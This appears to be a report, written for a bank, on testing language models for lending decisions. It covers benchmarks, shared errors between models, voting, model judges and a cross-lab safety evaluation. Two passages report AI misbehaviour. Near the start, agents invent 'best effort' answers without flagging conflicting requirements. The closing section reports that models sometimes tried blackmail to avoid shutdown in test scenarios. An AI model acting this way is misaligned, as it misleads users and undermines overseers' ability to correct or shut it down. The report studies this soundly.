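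The tasks come from six fields, and the scoring depends on the type of work. The table shows four example tasks, each with the best score any system achieved across its whole field.

| Work | Source of the task | Scoring | Best score in the field (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing interns | 24 CVs sent to a startup accelerator, from which the agent picks 6 | Overlap with the people whom the company decided to interview | 38.9 |
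| Buying computer parts | A spreadsheet of 2,000 board cards and a written list of requirements | A program checks the requirements and the cost | 88.1 |
| Planning clinical trials | Rules for when patients must attend, where one wrong date spoils the later ones | Numerical checks and a model judge | 50.1 |
| Investment research | Startups' business plans and meeting transcripts | A model judge and checks of the report's structure | 70.4 |

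Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code had the highest average score, 64.4 out of 100. The same model scored 53.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. GPT-5.2 scored 54.9 in GitHub Copilot and 39.5 in Claude Code. A company that compared only the models would have missed these differences, so the bank should test the complete system it plans to use, including its own software.

When a purchasing task had no solution, most agents made up a "best effort" answer without reporting that the requirements conflicted, a failure especially relevant to lending.

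Two experts, one marking strictly and one leniently, also marked the answers for a sample of the tasks that a model judge scored. They agreed on 84.7% of the points, with a kappa of 0.69. That is reasonable for judging long reports, but small differences between systems may depend on which expert does the marking.

Lu and colleagues report a margin of 1.8 points for the best system as a 95% confidence interval, but it is one standard deviation across three runs. A 95% interval for the average of three runs would be about 4.5 points either way, and wider if it allowed for the choice of tasks. Opus 4.6 scored 61.9 in Cursor and 61.3 in GitHub Copilot, so the results don't show that Claude Code is better than either. The 11-point gap to Codex is much harder to explain by chance. The scores are also out of date as a guide to what AI can do, since newer models have replaced all three closed models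 in the study.

### Benchmarks that changed decisions

Companies rarely publish their internal benchmarks, because a published test is no longer secret. Lu and colleagues found that their partners were cautious about sharing scoring criteria that contained competitive knowledge. Several of those partners raised their standards for acceptable work as they saw the agents improve.

AI companies have been more open about the coding tests they build, and some of these tests have changed decisions. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 from real software problems on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had people check the 500 tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI had used the benchmark to track how fast models were becoming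 able to work on their own, so the problem affected its safety work as well as its marketing.

According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis soon dropped SWE-Bench Pro, the recommended replacement, from two of its indices in favor of DeepSWE. Datacurve had built DeepSWE from 113 expert-checked problems, taken from private code to reduce the risk of contamination. By November, models were doing much worse on slightly modified DeepSWE tasks than on the originals. Taking tasks from private code evidently doesn't protect a benchmark for long once the tasks are public.

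Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode, a benchmark that tests more than whether code works. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* explains that agents get short, humanlike task descriptions and have to infer what the software's maintainers want. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the main set has 100 tasks, and the score is an average over five runs. Graders use a list of weighted criteria, and failing any criterion marked as a "blocker" reduces the score to zero. Cognition has since moved its public leaderboard to version 2.0.

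The bank could copy the blocker rule. A model that approves an ineligible applicant should get no credit for writing a clear and polite decision letter.

### A bank researcher's objections

Blair Hudson, a researcher at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, argues that internal benchmarks are attractive in principle but hard to keep up. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, gives five reasons:

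- Developers release new models faster than a regulated bank can test them.
- Running tests on hundreds of combinations of models and tasks is expensive.
- Before a bank can test a model on internal data, the supplier has to pass security, legal and data-protection checks, and the bank may have no contract with that supplier at all.
- It takes experts and several attempts to write questions that separate the best models.
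- Products and regulations change, so the questions need regular replacement.

Hudson's alternative is to reweight public benchmarks to suit banking. The method takes published scores on 452 benchmarks for 288 models, sorts the benchmarks into 41 kinds of work activity, and combines those into scores for 38 areas of banking. Each benchmark gets a weight:

weight = discrimination × coverage × recency

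Discrimination measures how widely the ten best recent scores are spread, coverage is the share of recent models with a score, and recency is higher when the newest models have been tested. The weight is the product of these three factors, each between 0 and 1, so a low value on any of them reduces it sharply. For example, a benchmark with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 has a weight of 0.054.

The method then treats each benchmark as a series of matches between pairs of models and rates them with the Elo system from chess. Every model starts with 1,500 points. After each match, its rating changes by 32 × weight × (result − expected result), where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The expected result is 0.5 when the two models have equal ratings, so a win then adds 16 points on a benchmark with a weight of 1 and less than 1 point on the benchmark with a weight of 0.054.

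This handles saturation well. When the leading models all score about the same on a benchmark, its discrimination falls towards zero and it stops counting, so nobody has to remove it.

Weighting benchmarks by the spread of their scores is much weaker against contamination. Hudson points out that a leaked benchmark loses its weight if all the top models score almost perfectly. But suppose ten models would each score 80, and one of them has seen the questions and scores 98. The standard deviation rises from 0 to 5.4. The benchmark now appears to separate the best models, so it gains weight, which favours the contaminated model.

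The method also doesn't verify scores, and it ignores missing ones, so a developer can leave out a bad result without penalty. A win by a tenth of a point counts as much as a win by 20 points. Yang and Chen's results suggest that many of these narrow wins are due to chance.

Public tests also match banking work loosely. Only 24 of the 41 work activities have any public benchmark. The "Loans and Deposits" score comes from two activities: judging the qualities of things or people, where MMLU counts towards the score, and checking information against standards, where tests of factual recall do. A model could therefore get a high lending score without applying a lending policy to an application. Hudson acknowledges that public tests of compliance work are scarce and calls the scores in such areas a weak signal.

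Hudson shows that the rankings barely change under different weighting formulas, with correlations above 0.90, but this doesn't mean that they predict how well a model does a bank's work. Someone would have to compare the rankings with results from an internal benchmark to find that out.

The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Hudson proposes the reweighted scores for drawing up a shortlist, and says the final choice should rest on a test written for the particular use. Most of the five objections are also much weaker for a bank with a shortlist, because it has to test only two or three models on one lending policy, not 288 models on every kind of work. Supplier checks remain an obstacle, but the bank would have to complete them for any model it intended to use.

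The objection about upkeep still holds, because a benchmark that nobody maintains will eventually test models against a lending policy the bank no longer uses. The bank needs to budget for loan officers' time every year and limit the benchmark to decisions where a wrong answer would cost more than that time.

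## Studies of agreement between models

Comparing two developers' models can check new applications, which an internal benchmark can't do because they arrive without known answers. The comparison works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

### How often two models are wrong together

On the bank's 400 test cases, model A was wrong 10% of the time and model B 8%, and both were wrong on 12 cases, or 3%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 10% × 8% = 0.8% of cases, or about 3 of the 400.

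The error correlation r measures this excess. Let E₁ be 1 when the first model is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let E₂ do the same for the second model. The average of E₁ is the model's error rate p₁, and its standard deviation is √(p₁(1 − p₁)). The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both models are wrong, so its average is the share of cases that both get wrong. The usual definition of a correlation then gives:

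r = (share both wrong − p₁p₂) / (√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)))

Rearranging it gives the share of cases on which both models fail:

share both wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are always the same, so this share is also the false-agreement rate. With more possible answers, the rate can be lower because the models may give different wrong answers. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) apply the formula to false claims, so p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts. The bank could do the same with its ineligible applications, where a false agreement means that both models wrongly approve an application.

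For the bank's two models, r = (0.03 − 0.008) / (0.300 × 0.271), or about 0.27. The table shows what other correlations would mean at the same error rates.

| Error correlation | Cases both models get wrong (of 400) | B's 32 errors that a disagreement reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | About 3 | About 29 |
| 0.27 (the bank's models) | 12 | 20 |
| 0.88 (the highest possible here) | 32 | 0 |

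Suppose a loan officer reviews the 48 cases on which the models disagree and always decides correctly. The error rate falls from B's 8% to 3%, a large improvement for reading 12% of the applications. But 12 of the 352 agreed answers are still wrong, and comparing the models doesn't reveal them. A real officer would also get some of the disputed cases wrong, since they are often borderline. With mistakes on a tenth of those cases, the final error rate would be about 4.2%.

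On new applications, the bank can observe how often the models disagree but not how often both are wrong. The disagreement rate is p₁ + p₂ minus twice the share both get wrong. Here that is 10% + 8% − 6% = 12%. If updates made both models wrong on another 2% of applications, their error rates would rise to 12% and 10%, but they would still disagree on 12%. A steady disagreement rate therefore does not prove that the models are working as well as before.

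### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a voting system compares the outputs. If the programs fail independently, and each fails once in a thousand runs, a given pair will fail together once in a million runs.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In the experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the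 researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while about 126 would be expected if their failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Working at different universities didn't prevent shared faults, as all the ones Knight and Leveson had analysed involved programs from both universities.

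Later writers have often blamed the 1986 results on unclear instructions. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), for example, lists shared readings of ambiguous specifications among the causes. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the common faults came from the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct. They suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

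Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. The original conclusion applied to one small program, and it was only that several versions might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that they were useless. The experiment was more damaging to some engineers' argument for saving money on testing by running two versions on many inputs and treating the output as correct whenever they agreed. The bank would be doing the same thing if it trusted every answer the models agreed on.

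Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They combined 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 attempts, 48 of which passed the 200 initial tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Many programs made the same geometric mistake about the smallest circle that contains three points. Among pairs of programs from different coding agents in which both had failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same tests.

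Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and counted a failure when at least two were wrong. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all individual failures. No group failed more than 419 times, but many groups reached that number, because voting can't remove an error that two of the three programs share.

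### The same wrong answer

The most extensive evidence on language models comes from multiple-choice exams. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question incorrectly. This excludes cases where the models agree because both are right. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford benchmark collection, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard.

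On HELM, where each question had three wrong options, when both models in a pair answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the leaderboard questions, which had up to ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Nearly all pairs agreed more often than expected by chance.

More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The researchers' regression on the HELM data predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, it predicts about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points.

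The comparison with random choice makes these figures look more alarming than they are. Exam writers deliberately include some tempting wrong options, so even people who had learned separately would often pick the same one. Some questions also have a wrong official answer, so two models that both answer correctly appear to share an error. These mistakes in the official answers would account for a growing share of recorded errors as models improve, which may explain part of the trend. But some shared errors are hard to explain in these ways. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

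Similar errors also affect the people the models assess. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each ranked the same job applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Employers should agree to some extent, because some applicants are better suited to a job. But if one bank's model wrongly rejects a borrower, the next bank's model could easily make the same mistake.

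Models can also be confident in a mistake that they share. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) asked models the same questions many times and treated a model as confident when it kept giving the same answer. The questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Ding compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of them. To estimate how often two models would match by chance, Ding shuffled their wrong answers among the questions while keeping each model's overall preference for particular options.

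| Claude model | Questions that it and GPT-4.1 both missed | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The excess is statistically significant for the two smaller Claude models but not for Opus 4.7. On the shared wrong answers, GPT-4.1 gave its usual answer in about 85% of attempts and the Claude models in about 78%, so the matches did not come from two models guessing. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions. Ding calls the comparison exploratory, and a dozen shared errors per pair are too few to give a precise rate. Some questions may also be faulty, such as one where the official answer is B and every model chose D.

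Asking one model repeatedly is a poor substitute for asking a second. In 77% of the GPQA results, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of attempts, and in 48% of those its most common answer was wrong. Newer models make fewer errors on such questions, but repetition can't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time. Some of the consistency came from the order of the options. When Ding reordered them, the accuracy of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini fell from 50% to 29%, although the size of this drop is uncertain because there were only 48 questions.

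### Majority votes and the limit on them

The majority answer from a group of models can be less accurate than the best single model's answer, even though a majority can outvote models that are wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) compared the two using 15 models and 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time.

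The 15 models answered about 75% of the questions correctly on average. If their errors had been independent, a majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions. But the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so their wrong votes often added up.

In a study by Manrique and colleagues, majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten points above the average model, so it would have been a sensible choice for somebody with no test results. They conclude that voting does not help, which is true for a user who already knows which model is best. The vote gave Command R, which answered 57.7% of the questions correctly, as much weight as Gemini.

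On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. The paper takes this as a sign that the models collectively have the knowledge and that voting fails to extract it. However, if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore very weak evidence of what the models know.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses the share of questions that every model gets wrong, β, to set a limit on all such schemes. No method that picks one of the models' answers can be right on more than 1 − β of the questions, whether it uses a vote or sends each question to a chosen model. For the bank's two models β is 3%, so no such method can be right on more than 97% of the test cases.

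Chen measured β with up to 67 models from 21 developers.

| Questions | All models wrong | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, open answers | 17 of 330 (5.2%) | 3.0% to 8.1% |
| Competitive programming | 5 of 63 (7.9%) | 2.6% to 17.6% |
| GPQA science, four options | 0 of 130 | 0% to about 3% |
| GPQA science, open answers | 10 of 79 (12.7%) | 6.2% to 22.0% |

In the first three rows, all the models fail together less often in science than in mathematics or programming, mostly because the science questions were multiple choice. With four options, a model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, so in a large group at least one model usually guesses correctly. When Chen removed the options and asked the models to write their own answers, the share of science questions that every model failed rose to more than a tenth. A panel of five models graded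 these answers, so some of the recorded failures may be grading errors.

The correlations between pairs of models are not enough to work out β for a group of three or more. Chen proves this in general, and an example with only four questions can illustrate it.

| Question | Models that are wrong in group 1 | Models that are wrong in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
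| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both groups, every model misses two questions and every pair misses one question together, so the two groups have the same error rates and pairwise correlations. But the three models never all fail on the same question in group 1, and they all fail on one of the four questions in group 2. A majority vote is right on one question in group 1 and on three in group 2. In Chen's mathematics data, a standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation between pairs predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of the questions, but they all failed on 5.2%.

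The gap between the best model and the limit is also hard to close. On the mathematics questions, the best model was right 83.6% of the time and the limit was 94.8%. To do better than the best model, a system has to predict which model will be right on each question. Chen tried four ways of predicting this on an easier mix of questions, and none did clearly better than always using the best model. One used GPT-5 mini to choose a model for each question, and it chose the best overall model every time.

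When Chen combined three models of unequal quality by vote, the vote did worse than the best of the three, by 2 points on average on the easier mix and 10 points on a harder set. Among models of similar quality, three different models beat three attempts by the best single model by an average of 2.7 points, and they did better in all 60 of Chen's splits of the data. A vote is therefore worth trying when the models are about equally good, as the bank's two are. A third model's vote could settle their 48 disagreements without an officer, though less reliably than an officer would. It couldn't correct the 12 errors the two models share, because they would always outvote it.

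### Why a different model family helps only a little

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing models with different origins reduces shared errors. They used 15 open-weight models from five families (series of related models, such as Llama or Qwen). Each model judged whether claims from five datasets were true. The researchers trained probes to read a verdict from each model's activations, then used the probes to compare families.

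With one kind of probe, Gorbett and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. False agreement was only slightly less common across families, at 8.9% of the false claims compared with 9.8% within families. With a second kind of probe, the correlation was again lower across families (0.35, compared with 0.42), but false agreement was slightly more common (8.9%, compared with 8.4%).

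The formula explains most of this. These probes were wrong about a fifth of the time, so two with independent errors would still both accept 4% to 5% of the false claims. The correlation term added about as much again. Reducing the correlation by a quarter shrinks only that term, by about one percentage point, and using a slightly less accurate second probe can cancel the gain.

Pairing models of different origins helps more when the models are more accurate. As error rates fall, p₁p₂ shrinks faster than the correlation term, which then makes up most of the total. For the bank's two models, the correlation term accounts for 2.2 of the 3 points. If the bank could find a partner for B that was as accurate as A but had a correlation of 0.17 instead of 0.27, about 3 of the 12 shared errors would disappear. That would be useful, but the bank can't count on achieving it by choosing a different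 brand. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs and datasets in the study, so it makes sense to measure the particular pair on the bank's own cases.

Gorbett and colleagues found that using probes to read answers from inside the models did not make errors more independent than using the models' text answers. When they adjusted the text answers to say "true" as often as the probes did, false agreement was 13.3% for the text and 9.1% for the probes. The probes' rate was lower because they were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as those in the text. The probes had an advantage because the researchers trained them on known answers and did not do the same for the text answers.

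### A lower bound without known answers

All the rates so far come from questions with known answers. Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove that two models share at least some errors on questions without them. They call the result the consistency floor. The bank could calculate it as follows:

1. It writes two opposite claims about each new application, "this application meets the policy" and "this application does not meet the policy". Exactly one of them is true.
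2. It asks each model about each claim in a separate request.
3. It counts the applications for which both models accept both claims.

In every case counted, both models have accepted the same false claim, whichever of the two claims is false. If this happens on 4 of 400 applications, the false-agreement rate for false claims is at least 1%, and the bank has proved this without an officer reading any files.

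The floor misses errors that don't involve a contradiction. If an applicant's income is too low, and both models accept the first claim and reject the second, they are consistent but wrong. Their answers alone can't show whether they are right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without known answers or further assumptions, no better lower bound exists. The only upper bound is the rate at which the models accept a common claim, so the answers alone can't rule out that every agreement is an error.

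In the experiments, the models' text answers had a bias towards "yes", which makes contradictions more common. After this bias was corrected, the floor captured 30% to 78% of the false agreement, depending on the dataset. On the three harder datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and the floor was 2% to 11%. The text answers were single words from models that did not reason first. A current model that reasons about a loan application will probably contradict itself less often, so the bank might get a floor of zero even if the two models share many errors.

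The method also depends on exactly one of the two claims being true. An incomplete application may neither meet nor fail the policy, so the bank would have to remove incomplete applications first.

### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement is much more informative than agreement, since two models that give different answers to the same yes-or-no question can't both be right. Their average error rate must be at least half the rate at which they disagree. For example, if they disagree on 12% of applications, their average error rate is at least 6%.

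Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how well disagreement picks out wrong answers. In their method, one model answers a question and a second model reads the question and the answer. The second model doesn't write anything. It only supplies the probability that it would have given to each token of the first model's answer, and a low probability serves as a warning. They combine the probabilities into a score called perplexity:

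score = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the second model gives each token. For a one-word answer, the score is 1/p. If the first model answers "yes" to a loan application and the second gives that word a probability of 90%, the score is about 1.1. If the second gives it 5%, the score is 20, and the bank should have somebody look at the application.

The researchers report accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. On the MMLU exam, the second model's score averaged 0.73, while a score based on the first model's own uncertainty reached 0.59. This matters because a model's own uncertainty gives no warning of a confident mistake, but a second model may give the mistaken answer a very low probability.

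The method takes little compute because the second model only reads the first model's answer. Having the second model write its own answer takes more compute but makes it possible to compare the two answers directly. Gorbett and Jana tested both methods on pairs of models whose accuracy differed by more than five points.

| Test | Second model's surprise | Plain comparison of answers |
|---|---|---|
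| MMLU, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA with a source text | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| TriviaQA without a source text | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.62 | 0.90 |

The plain comparison did at least as well on all four tests, and it works with closed models that return only text. In the bank's own data, disagreement flags 20 of B's 32 wrong answers and 28 of its 368 right ones, which gives a score of 0.77, within the same range.

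Comparison probably works best on mathematics, where so many wrong numbers are possible that two models that both go wrong will often reach different ones. This also makes Chen's results less worrying. Chen found that models fail together more often when they write open answers, but counted a joint failure even if all their wrong answers were different. Comparing the answers would have exposed many of these failures. The bank could use this by asking both models for the applicant's ratio of income to repayments as well as a yes or no. Two models that make different mistakes in the calculation may both answer "yes", but their ratios will differ.

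Pairing models of different origins helped more in this study than in the one on false agreement. On MMLU, some of the best results came from pairing models of similar size from different families. Qwen-7B scored 0.90 when checking OLMo-7B's answers, compared with 0.50 for OLMo's own uncertainty. A much stronger checker was no better on average for MMLU, but it did help on TriviaQA, where checking requires facts that the first model lacks. The two studies, which share two authors, measure different things. A second model can be very good at finding the first one's individual mistakes and still miss the mistakes they share.

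The warning fails when the two models have the same gaps in their knowledge. On TriviaQA, a measure of how improbable Mistral-7B's answers were under Qwen-7B scored 0.42, worse than chance, while a measure of Mistral-7B's own uncertainty scored 0.85. The study tested only small models, with at most 8 billion weights, and included no checker weaker than the model it checked.

This last limit matters to the bank. Many closed models don't return token probabilities, but the method needs them only from the checker. The bank could therefore run an open-weight model on its own computers and use that model's token probabilities to measure how unexpected a closed model's answers are, without sending the application to a second company. The checker would probably be weaker than the closed model, and Gorbett and Jana did not test that arrangement. The bank can test it on the 400 cases.

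### What the bank should do with the answers

Acting on a disagreement makes sense when there is a safe alternative with acceptable drawbacks. Knight and Leveson describe two systems from the 1980s that met this condition, and neither had to determine which of its two programs was right. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control some of its wing surfaces. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

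When the models disagree, the bank's safe alternative is to have a loan officer review the application. Among the 48 disagreements, the officer finds 20 of B's errors, or one for every 2.4 applications read, compared with one for every 12.5 if the officer read applications at random. If the second model's fees are small, reviewing the disagreements saves money whenever a wrong decision costs more than about two and a half reviews, which is almost certainly true of a loan. It would be harder to justify for a task such as sorting emails, where an error costs little and reviewing takes as long as doing the work from scratch.

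When the models agree, the chance that B's answer is right rises from 92% to 96.6%, since 340 of the 352 agreed answers were correct. If the bank assumed independent errors, it would expect about 99% and underestimate the remaining errors by a factor of more than three. The 96.6% is also uncertain because, with 12 shared errors in 400 cases, the true rate of false agreement could plausibly be from 1.6% to 5.2%.

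An accuracy of 96.6% on agreed answers may justify a quicker check of those applications, but it doesn't justify refusing somebody a loan without any check. The bank should also have officers fully review a random sample of the agreed answers, because a rise in shared errors won't show in either model's output. At the present rate, a monthly sample of 100 would contain about three or four errors. If the number rose to ten, the bank would know that shared errors had become more common.

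The 12 shared errors are worth examining more closely than the other mistakes. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, most of the faulty programs failed on the same two of the 15 conditions in the specification. If most of the shared errors involve one clause of the lending policy, such as the rule for income in a foreign currency, the bank can rewrite that clause and test both models again. Until both pass, it can send every application that depends on the clause to an officer, even when the models agree.

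## Model judges and common tests across developers

Comparing two models is easy when both answer "yes" or "no". But the bank also has to tell refused applicants why it refused them, and no simple program can decide whether a letter gives the real reason in words the applicant will understand. Organisations often use another language model, called a model judge, for this kind of grading. Testing companies and developers also use judges when they run one test on several companies' models, so a judge's mistakes can change a public ranking.

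### How a model judge works

The bank's software sends the judge the application, the lending policy, the letter and a written question, such as whether the letter names the rule that the applicant failed to meet. The judge replies "pass" or "fail". It can also read two letters about the same application and choose the better one, which suits qualities such as clarity that are hard to score in a single letter.

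A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of its position. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models as judges on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs, each with a correct choice. The judges had instructions to be impartial, and Kohli randomised the order of the answers, but all nine still leaned towards the answer labelled A. The bank can correct for this by sending each pair in both orders and counting a preference only if the judge picks the same answer both times.

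Judges may also be biased towards longer answers, or towards answers from themselves and similar models. The bank can test for both biases with letters that its loan officers have graded. Among pairs of letters that the officers consider equally good, a judge with no length bias should pick the longer one about half the time. To test for the second bias, the bank compares the judge's pass rates with the officers'. If model A, acting as judge, has a pass rate 8 percentage points above the officers' for its own letters, but only 2 points above for model B's, its bias towards its own letters is 6 points.

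A model judge can favour its own answers even without a preference for familiar style, because it tends to miss mistakes that it would make itself. Suppose model A grades 400 loan decisions by model B by comparing them with its own. It passes 12 of B's 32 errors and fails 28 of B's correct answers, so B scores 88% instead of the true 92%. If A graded its own decisions in the same way and gave the same answers again, it would score 100%, although 40 of its decisions were wrong.

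### Checking a judge against people

Before relying on a judge, the bank needs to know how often the judge's grades match the officers'. Suppose the officers grade a random sample of 500 letters and find 50 faulty. If the judge flags 40 of those 50, its detection rate is 80%. If it also flags 27 of the 450 sound letters, its false-alarm rate is 6%.

The next month the judge reads 5,000 new letters and flags 16% of them. The bank can correct that figure with a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

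true fault rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives (0.16 − 0.06) / (0.80 − 0.06), or about 13.5%. The estimate uses 5,000 letters, but the judge's error rates come from only 500, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 17%. The bank therefore can't be sure that its letters have got worse since the officers found faults in 10% of them.

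The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate as before. A new kind of loan could change that rate, as could an update to the judge, which may itself be a closed model, so the officers have to keep grading fresh samples.

Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. If the bank would need people to grade 2,000 letters without a judge, it would still need them to grade at least 1,000 with such a judge. A judge is more useful for choosing which letters to read first, as it was for two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed.

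### Why nine judges count as about two

When a single model judge is unreliable, taking the majority verdict of several helps less than one would expect from the number of judges, because they often make the same mistakes.

The calculation starts with the variance of each judge's errors, v, which measures how much they scatter. With n independent judges of equal quality, the variance of their average error is v/n. If the errors of every pair have a correlation of r, the variance rises to (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance:

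effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Kohli applied this to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. The average correlation across the 36 pairs of judges was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. On RewardBench the correlation was 0.44, which gives 1.99 votes. The "two" in the title is a rounded figure for results that ranged from 1.94 to 2.48.

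| Number of judges | Effective votes at r = 0.2 | At r = 0.391 | At r = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

Finding judges whose errors are less similar therefore helps more than adding judges, but Kohli found no easy way to do it. Taking only the best judge from each family gave 1.93 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason before answering lowered the number of effective votes and the panel's accuracy.

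The formula describes the scatter of an average, so it can't be used to predict how accurate a majority verdict will be. As Chen's four-question example showed, groups with identical pairwise correlations can differ widely in the accuracy of their majority votes. Kohli therefore also simulated nine judges with the same individual error patterns as the real ones but independent errors. On the main test, the simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, the real panel 72.0%, and the best single judge 71.8%. On the other three tests, the best single judge beat the real panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

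Agreement among all nine judges was also weaker evidence than it looks. They were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 main items and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas judges whose errors were independent would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Some of these errors are debatable, because people disagreed about many of the items and the judges may have shared a reasonable reading that most people rejected. This can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also concludes that item difficulty explains little of the gap, but measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, so an item that is easy for people and hard for every model would not count as difficult.

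Other research, including a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues, has favoured panels. Kohli says that study reached a different result because it compared panels with the average judge instead of the best one. The bank can use its 500 graded letters to find the best judge, and it would probably do better to pay officers to grade more letters than to pay for eight extra judges. Newer models may share more or fewer errors than the ones Kohli tested, so if the bank does use a panel, it should measure how correlated the judges' errors are.

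### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. OpenAI (2025) called it the first major exercise of this kind between laboratories. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public API, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, so the models were tested with less protection than customers normally get.

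Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI found a clear overall winner. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, no model was egregiously misaligned, and o3 did better than Claude Opus 4 in most respects. All the models sometimes tried blackmail to avoid being shut down when a scenario gave them a strong reason and an obvious chance.

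| Test and tester | Result | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the operator when a user objects (OpenAI) | The Claude models did slightly better than o3 | Testers had found the prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models |
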